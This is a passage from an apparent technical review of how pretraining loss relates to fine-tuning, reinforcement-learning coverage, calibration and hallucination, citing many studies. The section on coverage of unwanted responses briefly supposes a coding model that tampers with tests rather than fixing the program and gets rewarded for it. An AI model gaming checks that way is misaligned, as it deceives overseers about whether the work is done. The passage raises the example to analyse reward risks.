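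When the pretraining text was half English and half French, more pretraining steadily improved English-to-French translation. When it was all English, the BLEU score for translation quality rose at first, then became erratic and sometimes fell as pretraining continued. This happened when the models were fine-tuned on 42 million or 210 million tokens of translated text. With the full 21 billion tokens, pretraining made little difference.

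As BLEU fell, the fine-tuned model's cross-entropy on the translation data kept improving. Two other measures of translation quality, ROUGE and COMET, also got worse while the loss improved. So even the loss on the task itself, as opposed to the pretraining loss, can improve while the scores people care about get worse. One possible reason is that the loss measures each prediction after a correct partial translation, while BLEU measures translations in which the model builds on its own words.

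Isik and colleagues attribute the problem to poor alignment between the pretraining text and the task. Their alignment score depends on the shares of the source language, $P_s$, and the target language, $P_t$, in the pretraining text:

$$\mathcal{A} = P_s P_t + 0.7\,P_s + 0.8\,P_t$$

An even mix of English and French has an alignment score of 1 for English-to-French translation, and English alone has a score of 0.7. But the score doesn't predict where translation will fail to improve smoothly. English-to-German translation improved smoothly even after pretraining on French alone, which has a score of 0. Poor alignment seems to make these failures possible but not certain.

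In the chemistry study, the mismatch was in the task rather than the text. Sagawa and Kojima tested their models on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is active against HIV. The models kept getting better at filling in missing symbols in the formulas of the molecules used for these tasks, but often didn't get better at predicting the molecules' properties. A formula records which atoms a molecule contains and how they connect, so a model can learn the rules for writing formulas without learning much about what the molecules do.

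The effect depended on whether the loss fell because the model was larger or because it trained for longer. Larger models had lower loss and usually did better on the tasks. But when a model with about 5 million parameters trained for longer, its task performance peaked before the end of its first pass through the dataset, even though its loss kept falling. On 26 of the 36 tasks, lower loss during this run went with worse linear probe results. The dataset had 42.4 billion tokens, or about 8,700 per parameter, so overtraining may also have contributed.

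### Why base models can still follow one curve

These exceptions are compatible with the finding that base models trained on the same data fall on a single curve of score against loss. The main difference is when researchers measured the score:

| What went wrong | When the team scored the models | Largest model that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Different features at the same loss (Liu and colleagues) | After training a probe or fine-tuning | At most 730 million parameters |
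| Too little weight decay (Han and colleagues) | After fine-tuning | 1.5 billion |
| Overtraining (Springer and colleagues) | After instruction tuning | 1 billion |
| Too much width for the depth (Chen and Wei) | Before fine-tuning | 3 billion |
| Pretraining in the wrong languages (Isik and colleagues) | After fine-tuning | 3 billion |
| Longer training on molecules (Sagawa and Kojima) | After training a probe or fine-tuning | 5 million |

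The single-curve studies mostly tested base models without fine-tuning them. A model can have exactly the score its loss predicts and still respond badly to further training. In the weight-decay and overtraining experiments, the base models with the best scores before fine-tuning were not the best afterwards.

Only the comparison of width and depth concerns base models. Its averages matched, but wider models did better on some tasks and deeper models on others. Similarly, only 39% of tasks in the meta-analysis followed a nearly straight line.

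The size of the loss difference also matters. Du and colleagues' models covered such a wide range of losses that a deviation of two or three points would look like ordinary scatter on their plots, but the same deviation can decide the choice between two models of the same size with nearly equal losses. When the losses differ by only 0.002 nats, as in the sabotage experiment, they don't help in choosing between models. The weight-decay results are more troubling because the ranking reversed after fine-tuning even though the loss gap was fifty times as large.

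These problems persist even when the data is held fixed. In every experiment except the translation study's comparisons between languages, the models being compared were trained on text from the same source. The translation and chemistry failures occurred as models were trained on more of the same unsuitable material. Changing the corpus is a separate problem, which moves the curve itself.

None of these studies found a reversal in a language model with more than 3 billion parameters, a small size by current standards. The flatness results also come mostly from artificial text. Han and colleagues suggest that in very large or heavily overtrained models, a markedly lower loss may matter more than extra plasticity. Until someone tests this at scale, the safest way to choose between base models with similar losses is to fine-tune each and compare the results, which takes far less compute than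 pretraining.

### Effects on safety training

Developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so a base model that learns poorly from fine-tuning might also learn poorly from safety training. Of these studies, only the one on weight decay measured this. Springer and colleagues used conversations that Anthropic collected to make assistants helpful and harmless, but tested instruction following and general knowledge, not harmlessness.

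Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples. They gave the models 100 harmful prompts, and an automated scorer rated each answer from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. They report that models with more weight decay than the usual 0.1 did better on this test, as they did on the other fine-tuning tasks.

This measures a disposition only narrowly, since a model that refused everything would also look safe on 100 harmful prompts. For the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, moderately increasing weight decay also lowered the pretraining loss, so their results can't separate the effect of plasticity from that of better prediction. Only the results from the models trained on 140 tokens per parameter can separate the two, because the usual weight decay gave the lowest loss in that group.

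## How pretraining limits what post-training can achieve

Overtraining and too little weight decay can make a base model harder to fine-tune, but pretraining also limits post-training more directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a scorer rewards the good attempts, and training makes those attempts more probable. If no attempt earns a reward, training has nothing to reinforce, so the base model must already produce a good response at least occasionally. The probability it gives to good responses is called its coverage.

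### A good answer has to turn up first

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this with a deliberately simple task. They rewarded four models from Alibaba's Qwen family for producing one exact film quotation and gave no credit for near misses:

| Model | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
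| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model never produced the quotation and so learned nothing. The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of all four models on the quotation, which raised their starting rates to between 8% and 43%. After the same reinforcement learning, each succeeded at least 92% of the time.

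Many training methods also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. In the version that Clay and colleagues describe, the model maximises its reward divided by a constant *c*, minus the KL divergence from the new model to the old one. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the best possible solution is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/c}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the chance of success before training and *p′* the chance afterwards. With *c* = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of success by 148. A success rate of 1% becomes 60%, but a rate of one in a million becomes only 0.015%.

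Some methods leave out the penalty, but the model still has to produce a correct answer. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, 64 attempts have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of including a correct answer.

### Measuring coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give coverage an exact definition. Take a prompt *x*, draw a complete response *y* from the true distribution *p*, and compare its true probability with the probability *q* that the model gives it:

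$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim p}\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

They call this the coverage profile. It is a failure rate despite its name, so lower is better. If it is 0.05 at *N* = 1,000, the model gives 5% of the responses drawn from the data a probability at least 1,000 times too low.

*N* corresponds to a sampling budget because a response that is 1,000 times too rare takes about 1,000 times as many attempts to find. Chen and colleagues make this precise for best-of-*N* sampling, which draws *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the coverage failure at a factor of 100 is at most one half, about 920 samples are enough to bring the model's expected reward to within that failure rate, plus 0.01, of the comparison distribution's. But every model has some task on which its expected reward with *N* samples is lower than the comparison distribution's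 by at least half the model's coverage failure at a factor of 2*N*.

The coverage profile and the KL divergence both summarize ln(*p*/*q*) for a whole response. The KL divergence is its mean, and the coverage profile is the share of responses for which it is at least ln *N*. Two models with the same mean can have different tails. One model might underestimate the probability of every response by a factor of 148, or 5 nats. Another might assign exactly the right probability to 95% of responses and underestimate the rest by 100 nats. Both have a KL divergence of 5 nats, but at *N* = 1,000 the first has no coverage failures and the second fails on 5% of responses.

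A low mean still limits the tail:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

The KL divergence here is for the whole response, so it adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 500-token response. The bound on coverage failure is then 0.85 at *N* = 1,000 and 0.39 at *N* = 1,000,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take an *N* of about 10²².

These figures are also optimistic, because they assume an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, a sixteenth of the estimate above for Chinchilla. At 0.16 nats per token, the bound is uninformative until *N* reaches about 10³⁵, and longer responses require an even larger *N*. If the bound described real models, sampling would almost never produce a good long answer.

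### Why coverage is better than the bound

The bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, so no better formula holds for every pair. But training doesn't produce models at random, and the models it produces tend to fail in a particular way.

Suppose one response has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the response never appears. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Yet the coverage failure is only 0.001, however large *N* is, because the missed response has a true probability of only 0.001. In general, a single missed response can make the KL divergence, which is a mean, arbitrarily large, but it adds at most its own probability to the coverage failure.

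Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for the model that fits the training data best. Up to constant factors,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \;\lesssim\; \frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{\ln N} + C_{\text{coarse}}$$

Both terms depend on the number of different models that training could have produced, relative to the number of training examples. The fine term counts models as different even if they disagree slightly, and it shrinks as *N* grows. The coarse term counts them as different only if they disagree by a large amount, and it allows for responses too rare to learn. Neither term depends explicitly on response length, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to it. In this sense, coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy.

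The proof uses the fact that badly underrating responses raises a model's training loss. Suppose a model underrates 5% of 10,000 training responses by a factor of 1,000. Its total loss on those 500 responses is then at least 500 × 6.9, or about 3,450 nats, higher than the true distribution's. To still fit the training data best, the model would have to make up the difference by predicting other training responses better than the true distribution does, which is possible only by luck. The number of candidate models limits how large a lucky gain can be. The proof doesn't depend on response length because it needs only a minimum for the loss added by underrating a response, not a maximum.

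The team tested this on a path-finding task with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate steps. After training, the KL divergence was proportional to the number of steps, while coverage was about the same for all three lengths.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that one of the available models matches the true distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit. For a simplified linear model trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can depend on length after all. Rescaling the gradients to a similar size removes the dependence. They suspect, but haven't proved, that Adam, a widely used optimiser, has a similar effect.

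The training text also has to contain good responses. If only 10% of its responses to a prompt are correct, coverage failure can be ten times as high on the correct responses as on the text as a whole. Rarity weakens the guarantees for classification tasks in the same way.

### When a lower loss reduces coverage

In another path-finding experiment, Chen and colleagues saw coverage get worse while the KL divergence kept falling. The model read a graph as a list of connections and wrote a path to a goal. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data always followed one of them. A rule about odd and even numbers determined that path in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10%. The clue to which rule applied was too hard for the model to learn.

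The team first trained the model on a broader mix of graphs and then fine-tuned it on these. The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved at first, but worsened later in the run as the model concentrated on the more common rule.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model only ever chooses between the two rules and can't tell which applies. It can either split its probability evenly or match the frequencies in the data:

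| | Even split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Coverage failure at *N* = 5 | 0% | 10% |
| Success with one sample | 50% | 82% |
| Success with five samples | 97% | 94% |

Matching the data halves the KL divergence and improves results for anyone who takes a single sample, but it worsens them for anyone who can take five and check them, because the model now produces the less common rule too rarely. The decline in the real experiment happened during fine-tuning on a task designed to produce it, so it isn't evidence that ordinary pretraining has the same effect.

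Developers can't compute the coverage profile, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints in a tournament. Each checkpoint is compared with every other one by measuring the share of held-out responses to which the other gives at least *N* times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is the largest such share, and the tournament selects the checkpoint with the lowest score. A checkpoint that scored 2% would be chosen over one that scored 6%, even if its average loss were higher. In the path-finding experiment, the tournament selected checkpoints that did better with repeated sampling than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

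### What reinforcement learning does to pass@k

Researchers usually estimate coverage on a real task with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. For mathematics, they compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning directly from those base models, without fine-tuning them first. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

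With one attempt per problem, the trained models outperformed the base models, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Averages can cross like this if training makes a model reliable on most problems and worse on a few. For example, a base model that solves each problem in 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@128 of almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on four-fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 72% but pass@128 falls to 80%.

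A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. For grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest, and the trained model to 23. For AIME, a difficult American competition, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6, which is too few problems to support a firm conclusion. Overall, guessing doesn't seem to explain the result.

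One study concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. The finding concerns reinforcement learning as practised on open models in early 2025, and the study suggests that longer training or better exploration might change it.

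### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, got a different result by starting earlier. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. At the checkpoint after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The 18% figure excludes some runs that failed to improve. Such failures occurred with checkpoints from before 10 billion tokens.

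Reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint also raised pass@32. When Bansal and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, that step raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. They conclude that the fine-tuning caused the narrowing.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested hadn't had any fine-tuning either. The disagreement more likely comes from the number of attempts. Many of the base models in the earlier study overtook their trained versions only at values of *k* above 32, the highest value that Bansal and colleagues tested. Their checkpoints were also much less capable and so had more to gain.

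Controlled tasks provide stronger evidence, because researchers know which skills the model has. In Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 48213 into 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit, turning 48213 into 78213. The test problems combined two to four operations, and a model earned a reward only if every step was right. These are some of the results, averaged over three training runs:

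| Model | Earlier training | pass@1 before and after | pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Each operation alone | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Each operation alone | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plus 300 combined examples | 19% → 87% | 53% → 97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

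Before reinforcement learning, all these models could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but Qwen3-1.7B still didn't learn to combine them. Gemma seems to be an exception, since it failed every test problem before reinforcement learning and still improved. But Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave reinforcement learning a few successes to reinforce.

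The rise in pass@64 means that models learned to solve problems they had failed in 64 attempts, so training did more than make common answers more common. Whether this is a new ability depends partly on the definition, because no finite number of attempts can distinguish an impossible answer from a very rare one. The improvement still matters in practice to anyone who can't draw a million samples.

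A more informative reward can also help. Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single AIME problem that it had solved in 3.9% of attempts before training. Rewarding only the final answer raised its success rate to 10.2%. Giving partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%, and some of the solutions took a different route from the reference solution.

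Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model. But a model that succeeds in 3.9% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 128, so by the pass@k standard it could already solve the problem. When they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate fell to zero and stayed there under both rewards, although with partial credit it recovered some of the intermediate steps. Partial credit therefore made learning from rare successes far more efficient, but it didn't produce the full answer when the model started with no successes. It also requires knowing the intermediate results in advance, which is seldom possible for an unsolved problem.

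These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can combine the base model's skills in new ways, as long as some attempts earn a reward. They give little reason to expect reinforcement learning to supply a missing skill on its own. In Qu's experiment, models that had never seen the second operation learned nothing from reinforcement learning, and improved only after 300 combined examples had introduced that operation.

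### Predicting which problems will improve

If coverage sets the limit, a developer should be able to forecast the result of post-training by measuring coverage beforehand. Among the checkpoints Bansal and colleagues tested, those with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards.

Pretraining data affected the gains from reinforcement learning more than model size did. On competition problems, reinforcement learning improved a 4-billion-parameter model no more than a 1-billion-parameter one, although the larger model started from a higher score. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gains much larger. Increasing size alone would have been a poor way to get a stronger reasoning model here, even though larger models normally reach a lower loss on the same text.

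According to Qu, a 2025 study by Kang and others found that models with better scores after fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large *k* and loss on held-out examples better predicted the final results.

Forecasting gains on individual problems is harder. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, collected 18 post-training runs that began from one of two models with 1.5 billion parameters. The study looked at competition problems that the starting model solved occasionally, but in no more than about 10% of attempts. Independent runs from the same starting model largely agreed on which problems improved. Given the remaining disagreement, the best correlation that any forecast could be expected to reach was about 0.9. These are the correlations for several forecasts available before training:

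| Forecast based on | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average log-probability per token of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Total log-probability of a correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| A larger related model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Highest correlation to be expected | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The best forecasts captured 30% of the predictable variation for one starting model and 24% for the other. This share is the squared ratio of the forecast's correlation to the highest possible correlation.

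Developers often use the loss on a correct solution in place of accuracy. This loss is the average log-probability per token with its sign reversed, and it predicted gains poorly. The total log-probability predicted them better for both models, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. This would be expected if gains depend on the chance of producing the whole solution. The starting model's success rate had a low correlation with gains partly because the chosen problems all had low success rates to begin with.

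These results are consistent with the smoother relationship found by Bansal and colleagues, who compared scores before and after training. A model's final score partly reflects its initial ability. When Duan forecast final accuracy instead of the gain, the same signals captured more than half of the predictable variation.

The gains from an earlier post-training run predicted a new run's gains better than the signals in the table did. A single earlier run had an average correlation of 0.52 with a new run from the first starting model and 0.34 from the second, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the signals combined. Part of this advantage came from both runs using the same estimate of the starting success rate, but the earlier run still predicted better when Duan used separate estimates. This method can't be used on a model that nobody has post-trained yet. Results also carry over poorly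 between models, since the gains from the two starting models had a correlation of only 0.25.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

At the frontier, a larger training run doesn't guarantee a more useful model. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still did better on most tests of reasoning and coding. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI gained more by expanding post-training than it would have from another very large pretraining run.

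The comparison shows that finished models can't be ranked by the size of their training runs. It can't show which model had the lower pretraining loss, because OpenAI hasn't published the loss or the compute for either. It also doesn't show that pretraining had stopped mattering, because GPT-5's post-training still needed a base model that could produce good solutions to reinforce.

### Coverage of unwanted responses

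The mathematics of coverage also applies to unwanted responses. A base model with good coverage of web text rarely assigns far too low a probability to any common kind of text, including deception, abuse and dangerous instructions. This is an inference from the definitions, since none of these experiments measured coverage of harmful behaviour.

Even a very rare harmful response will turn up if people sample the model often enough. Reinforcement learning could also amplify such a response if the reward is faulty. For example, if the scorer checks only whether the tests pass, a coding model that occasionally tampers with the tests instead of fixing the program would be rewarded for tampering. Post-training can also make unwanted responses rarer, though how long such changes last is a separate question. A test with few samples can't establish that these responses are gone, because a model that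 misbehaves in 2% of attempts has about an 8% chance of completing 128 attempts without misbehaving.

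## Calibration and factual errors as products of the training objective

Calibration has the best-explained link to pretraining of any protective capability. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right, so a user can tell which ones need checking. Theorists can explain in some detail why minimising cross-entropy should produce calibration, and a closely related argument explains why it also makes base models state falsehoods.

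Calibration alone is a modest standard. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. The forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

### Counting every way of saying "Paris" as one answer

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, so the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D are its confidence in each option. A model is calibrated at the token level if these probabilities match how often the options are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that pretrained models were often well calibrated on these questions, and that calibration improved with model size.

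Open questions are harder because one answer has many wordings. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France 50 times and gets these replies:

| Reply | Times |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 18 |
| "It's Paris" | 10 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 7 |
| "Rome" | 10 |
| "Berlin" | 5 |

Only 36% of the replies use the most common wording, but 70% mean Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call this 70% the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, on questions where 70% of its replies give the same answer, that answer is right about 70% of the time.

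Token-level calibration doesn't guarantee this. Kalai and Vempala point out that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were naturally calibrated on tokens, yet mostly produced gibberish.

### Why training should remove miscalibration

Suppose a model is 70% confident in its top answer to each of a group of questions, but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by scaling down the probabilities of all wordings of its top answer until they total 60%, and scaling up the probabilities of all other answers in proportion. When the top answer is right, this adds ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154 nats, to the loss. When it is wrong, this subtracts ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288 nats. Since the top answer is right 60% of the time, the average loss falls by 0.023 nats per answer.

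Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should not leave such an easy gain unused. Their argument has three steps, with different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss | Full proof, for any way of grouping answers |
| Pretraining uses up every correction that is easy to learn | Assumption, backed by a theorem about a simpler case |
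| The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict its own mix of answers before it starts writing | Proof of a weaker claim |

They call the property in the top row local loss optimality. It is much weaker than the lowest possible loss, because it rules out only one kind of improvement. A model can get most capitals wrong and still be unable to lower its loss by adjusting its confidence. A more general version of the theorem covers models that are only nearly calibrated. For cross-entropy, a calibration error of 0.1 means that corrections could lower the loss by at least 0.02 nats per answer, which agrees with the 0.023 in the example.

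Błasiok and others proved the theorem behind the assumption in earlier work. If a small network can represent a set of corrections, then applying them to the best-fitting network from a slightly larger family would barely lower its loss. The theorem applies to the best fit, and nobody has proved that ordinary training of a large language model gets close enough to it.

The remaining step is needed because a language model can't adjust a whole answer at once. It has to change the probability of each token as it writes. If *g* is the chance that the answer will end up being the top one once a given token is in place, the correction multiplies that token's probability by

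$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The number τ sets the strength of the correction. Lowering 70% to 60% requires $e^{\tau}$ = 0.643. If the model starts with "Paris", *g* is 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it starts with "Rome", *g* is 0 and the factor is 1. If "The" leads to Paris 70% of the time, its factor is 0.75, which the rescaling cancels exactly, because "The" reveals nothing about which city will follow.

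So the model needs an estimate of *g* from the first token onwards. To make this estimate, it only has to predict its own answer, not the correct one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected probabilities from these estimates, but not that training will find the circuit. Predicting its own answer should be easy for the model when the question asks for the capital of France and hard when the problem takes ten steps to solve.

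The argument also assumes that the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Rare emergencies may be another exception because, as with rare skills, training puts little pressure on the model to learn a correction that barely lowers the average loss.

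### Testing base and instruction-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with roughly 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered either in a word or phrase or in a sentence. On the mathematical problems, they also answered in a third style, chain-of-thought, writing out intermediate steps before the answer. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question for each of more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style.

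Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Calibration can be much worse with chain-of-thought or instruction tuning. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had calibration errors of about 0.02 and 0.03 in the two direct styles. The other four combinations, which involved chain-of-thought, instruction tuning or both, had errors from 0.15 to 0.95. An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model is nearly certain of its answers and almost all of them are wrong.

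Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on the math problems. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the rest scatter over different wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but its share, which serves as the model's confidence, is only 60%. When this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy approaches 100% while confidence stays far below it. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

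To test the proposed cause, the team gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small trainable add-on and trained it to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Calibration was good when this was easy to learn and poor when it was hard, which was mostly with chain-of-thought. This fits the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and response style, all on GSM8K, and something else about chain-of-thought could explain both the difficulty and the poor calibration.

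The semantic calibration of base models did not improve with accuracy, which the team used as a proxy for scale. Models with under a billion parameters were already well calibrated. This differs from the older results on multiple-choice questions. It also bears on the claim that lower loss makes models safer, because it suggests that the training objective produces semantic calibration early and that reducing loss further adds little.

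A lower loss can make a model's confidence more useful even when the model is already calibrated. For example, two models might each answer half of a set of questions correctly. The first is 50% confident in every answer. The second is 90% confident in half of its answers and 10% confident in the rest, and those answers are right 90% and 10% of the time. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence helps a user find the mistakes. The loss from predicting whether the top answer is right is 0.69 nats for the first model and 0.33 for the second.

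### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. Even if every statement in the training text is true, a model can't work out facts of this kind that it has never seen. A classic method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how much probability the model should leave for unseen ones. If half the reports in a large collection describe a lunch that appears only once, about half of all new reports will describe a lunch that isn't in the collection.

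A calibrated model must therefore give about half its probability to lunches it hasn't seen. False lunches vastly outnumber true ones, and the model can't tell them apart, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

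*M* is the share of facts that appear once, *F* the number of true facts, *H* the number of possible false ones, and *n* the number of training documents. For a perfectly calibrated model with *M* = 0.5, a million documents, and a million possible false facts for every true one, the limit is 49%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to errors of every kind. They use the model to judge whether a statement is valid, by checking whether it gives the statement more than a threshold probability. The test mixes true statements from the training distribution with an equal share of random errors. Without prompts, the result is

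$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_judge is its error rate at judging validity. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and the threshold is 1/|*E*|. The calibration term δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and their true total probability. The version with prompts replaces |*V*| with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt and |*E*| with the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

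Take questions about birthdays. Suppose a model knows 70% of the dates perfectly and has never seen the other 30%, for which it gives each of 365 dates an equal chance. The terms are then as follows:

- Each unseen date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model wrongly rejects 30% of the true statements. True statements are half the test, which makes err_judge 0.15.
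- A question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 0.0055.
- The model gives the known dates exactly the probability they deserve, so δ is zero.

The lower limit is 0.30 − 0.0055, or 29.5%. The model's actual error rate is 29.9%, since it occasionally guesses right.

The model could avoid every error by answering "I don't know" to the unfamiliar 30%. If the training text always gives a date, this would raise δ to 0.3, and the inequality would no longer guarantee any errors. Cross-entropy training discourages this answer because, on each unfamiliar birthday, the expected loss is 5.9 nats if the model spreads its probability over all the dates, but 10.5 if it puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the rest. Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model would abstain only about as often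 as the text does.

A calibrated model can therefore still make false statements. For an unfamiliar birthday, the model in the example gives each date a confidence of 1 in 365, and each is right 1 time in 365. Asking repeatedly reveals its uncertainty, but any single reply is one specific date that is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it was known. They got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the birthday is in autumn). Any one of these replies would have misled a user, but the disagreement among them showed that they were guesses.

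### How far the theorems reach

Neither theorem implies that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looks up answers in a database and says "I don't know" when it finds none makes no errors, and Kalai and colleagues stress that their argument for unavoidable errors concerns base models.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem also doesn't apply to facts that appear many times, or to arithmetic, which follows rules. Invented book titles and court cases need another explanation, such as limited capacity, because most real ones appear in several places. The inequality for judging validity covers some of these other causes. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

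Kalai and Vempala's bound also depends on the assumption that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. Without it, according to *Innovation* (2026), the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The newer theorem for arbitrary facts has a correction of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples, which is large for small samples. If a fifth of the examples are birthdays that appear once, the theorem guarantees that a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 8% with a million examples and at least 18% with 100 million.

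Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to express the relation between hallucination, miscalibration and facts that appear only once in the training data as an equation with fixed coefficients. Miao and Kearns kept only the qualitative relation because the coefficients varied widely across model types, model sizes and datasets. The theory therefore explains which facts a base model will get wrong better than it predicts how many.

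### How post-training breaks calibration

Post-training can move a model away from calibration, so that its outputs no longer match the frequencies of its training text, in two ways that have opposite effects on safety. The model may learn to abstain, which misleads people less, or to give its best guess every time, which misleads them more. A report that says only that post-training "harmed calibration" could refer to either change.

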